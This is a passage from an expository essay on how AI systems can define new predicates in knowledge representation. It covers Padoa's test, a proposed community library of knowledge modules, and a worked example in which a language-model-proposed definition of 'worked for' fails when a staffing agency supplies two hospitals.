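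Robot planning offers a stricter test of a new predicate, because a robot can check whether its actions work. Suppose a kitchen robot has predicates for holding a bottle and for a cup being underneath. It pours successfully once, but the next time nothing comes out because the cap is on. Every predicate has the same value in both situations, yet the outcomes differ, so, as in Padoa's test, the vocabulary lacks something. A language model can propose capOn(bottle), along with code that detects whether the cap is on in a camera image, and developers can keep the predicate if the robot then succeeds more often.

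Some predicates about people would pass a similar test. "Pays the wages of" predicts whose name appears on Ada's payslip, so a developer could measure whether adding it improves predictions. A predicate such as "is loyal to" would be much harder to test, because people disagree about which events count as evidence.

### A shared library of modules

In 2025 more than 50 researchers discussed a successor to Cyc at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) came out of that workshop, and its authors include people who had worked on Cyc, Wikidata and SRI's knowledge base. It proposes an open library of knowledge modules, modelled on Hugging Face, a website where people share trained AI models. An engineer could install a module with one command, as programmers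 install other software.

Contributors would add rules, constraints or causal models, each with its source and the context in which it applies. Language models would draft much of this material and people would check it. A nonprofit foundation would run the library under a permissive licence, which the group considers essential because Cyc's restrictions kept many people from using that system. The group also wants each module to serve a particular task, unlike SUMO and BFO, which do not target one.

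The proposal gives up the single shared vocabulary. The group would rather have tools that let different representations work together than debate which one is ideal. But it concedes that translating between formalisms is still hard, and that knowledge written in one usually can't be used in another.

Its own example of an ambiguous word shows what could go wrong between modules. "The bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol" use "contains" in two senses. A module for kitchen robots might define it as holding something that can be poured out, while a chemistry module might define it as having an ingredient. Each definition is sound, but if an engineer installs both modules and treats the two predicates as one, the robot may conclude that it can remove the alcohol from the wine by tipping the glass.

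The comparison with Hugging Face hides this problem. People can usually test a downloaded model alone on the task at hand, but knowledge modules are most useful when a program combines them, which requires their terms to agree. The workshop's "overwhelming consensus" that AI needs such a resource is also weak evidence of demand, since attendees had come to discuss building one. Schema.org grew because search engines offered site owners something in return. The proposal names language models as its first use case but has no comparable incentive for contributors yet.

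### The four questions side by side

| | Can it express a new question? | Will two people read a term alike? | Can a program check terms against each other? | Does meaning stay stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema.org | after review, or at once with a private name | usually for a date, less so for worksFor | types only, and loosely | mostly, though definitions widen |
| Plain sentences | almost always | as well as they read English | hardly at all | as stable as ordinary usage |
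| Predicates on demand | almost always | if they see the same definition | if the definitions are formulas | only if somebody saves them |
| Proposed modules | if someone writes a module | probably, within one module | within a module, rarely between two | depends on each module's maintainers |

The third column matters most when users can't see the definitions. Any of the four approaches could define new predicates from existing ones, which makes such checks possible.

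### Defining "worked for"

Suppose a user wants "worked for" to cover people on an organisation's payroll and agency staff placed there, but not contractors or volunteers. The vocabulary has employsIn(organisation, person, year), whose comment counts agency staff as employees of the agency. It also has suppliesStaffTo(agency, organisation, year). A language model might propose this definition:

$$\text{workedFor}(o,p,y) \leftrightarrow \text{employsIn}(o,p,y) \vee \exists a\,\bigl[\text{employsIn}(a,p,y) \wedge \text{suppliesStaffTo}(a,o,y)\bigr].$$

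Under this definition, a person worked for an organisation if the organisation, or an agency that supplied staff to it, employed them. Because the definition uses only old predicates, nobody has to ground a new symbol, and two people who agree on those predicates will also agree on workedFor. A program can check that workedFor never gets a lower probability than employsIn.

The definition is wrong, however, if the agency supplies two hospitals.

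| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| The agency employs Ada | yes | yes |
| The agency supplies staff to St Mary's | yes | yes |
| The agency supplies staff to St Luke's | yes | yes |
| Where Ada works | St Mary's | St Luke's |
| "Ada worked for St Mary's", as the user means it | true | false |
| The definition's answer for St Mary's | true | true |

The situations agree on both predicates, so by Padoa's test no formula over those two can separate them. The mistake also changes the probability. The earlier probabilities were 0.10 for Ada being on the payroll, 0.55 for her being an agency nurse at St Mary's and 0.15 for no tie at all. If two-thirds of that 0.15 is for her working for the same agency at St Luke's, the definition gives 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.75 instead of the correct 0.65.

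The vocabulary needs a new basic predicate, such as placedAt(agency, person, organisation, year). The definition then becomes:

$$\text{workedFor}(o,p,y) \leftrightarrow \text{employsIn}(o,p,y) \vee \exists a\;\text{placedAt}(a,p,o,y).$$

Someone has to write a comment for placedAt and ground it, perhaps with agency invoices. Developers could have one language model write definitions while another looks for pairs of situations like A and B, though the second model may also miss the second hospital.

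A defined predicate also inherits every change to the predicates beneath it, so the formula should refer to a fixed version, such as employsIn_v1.
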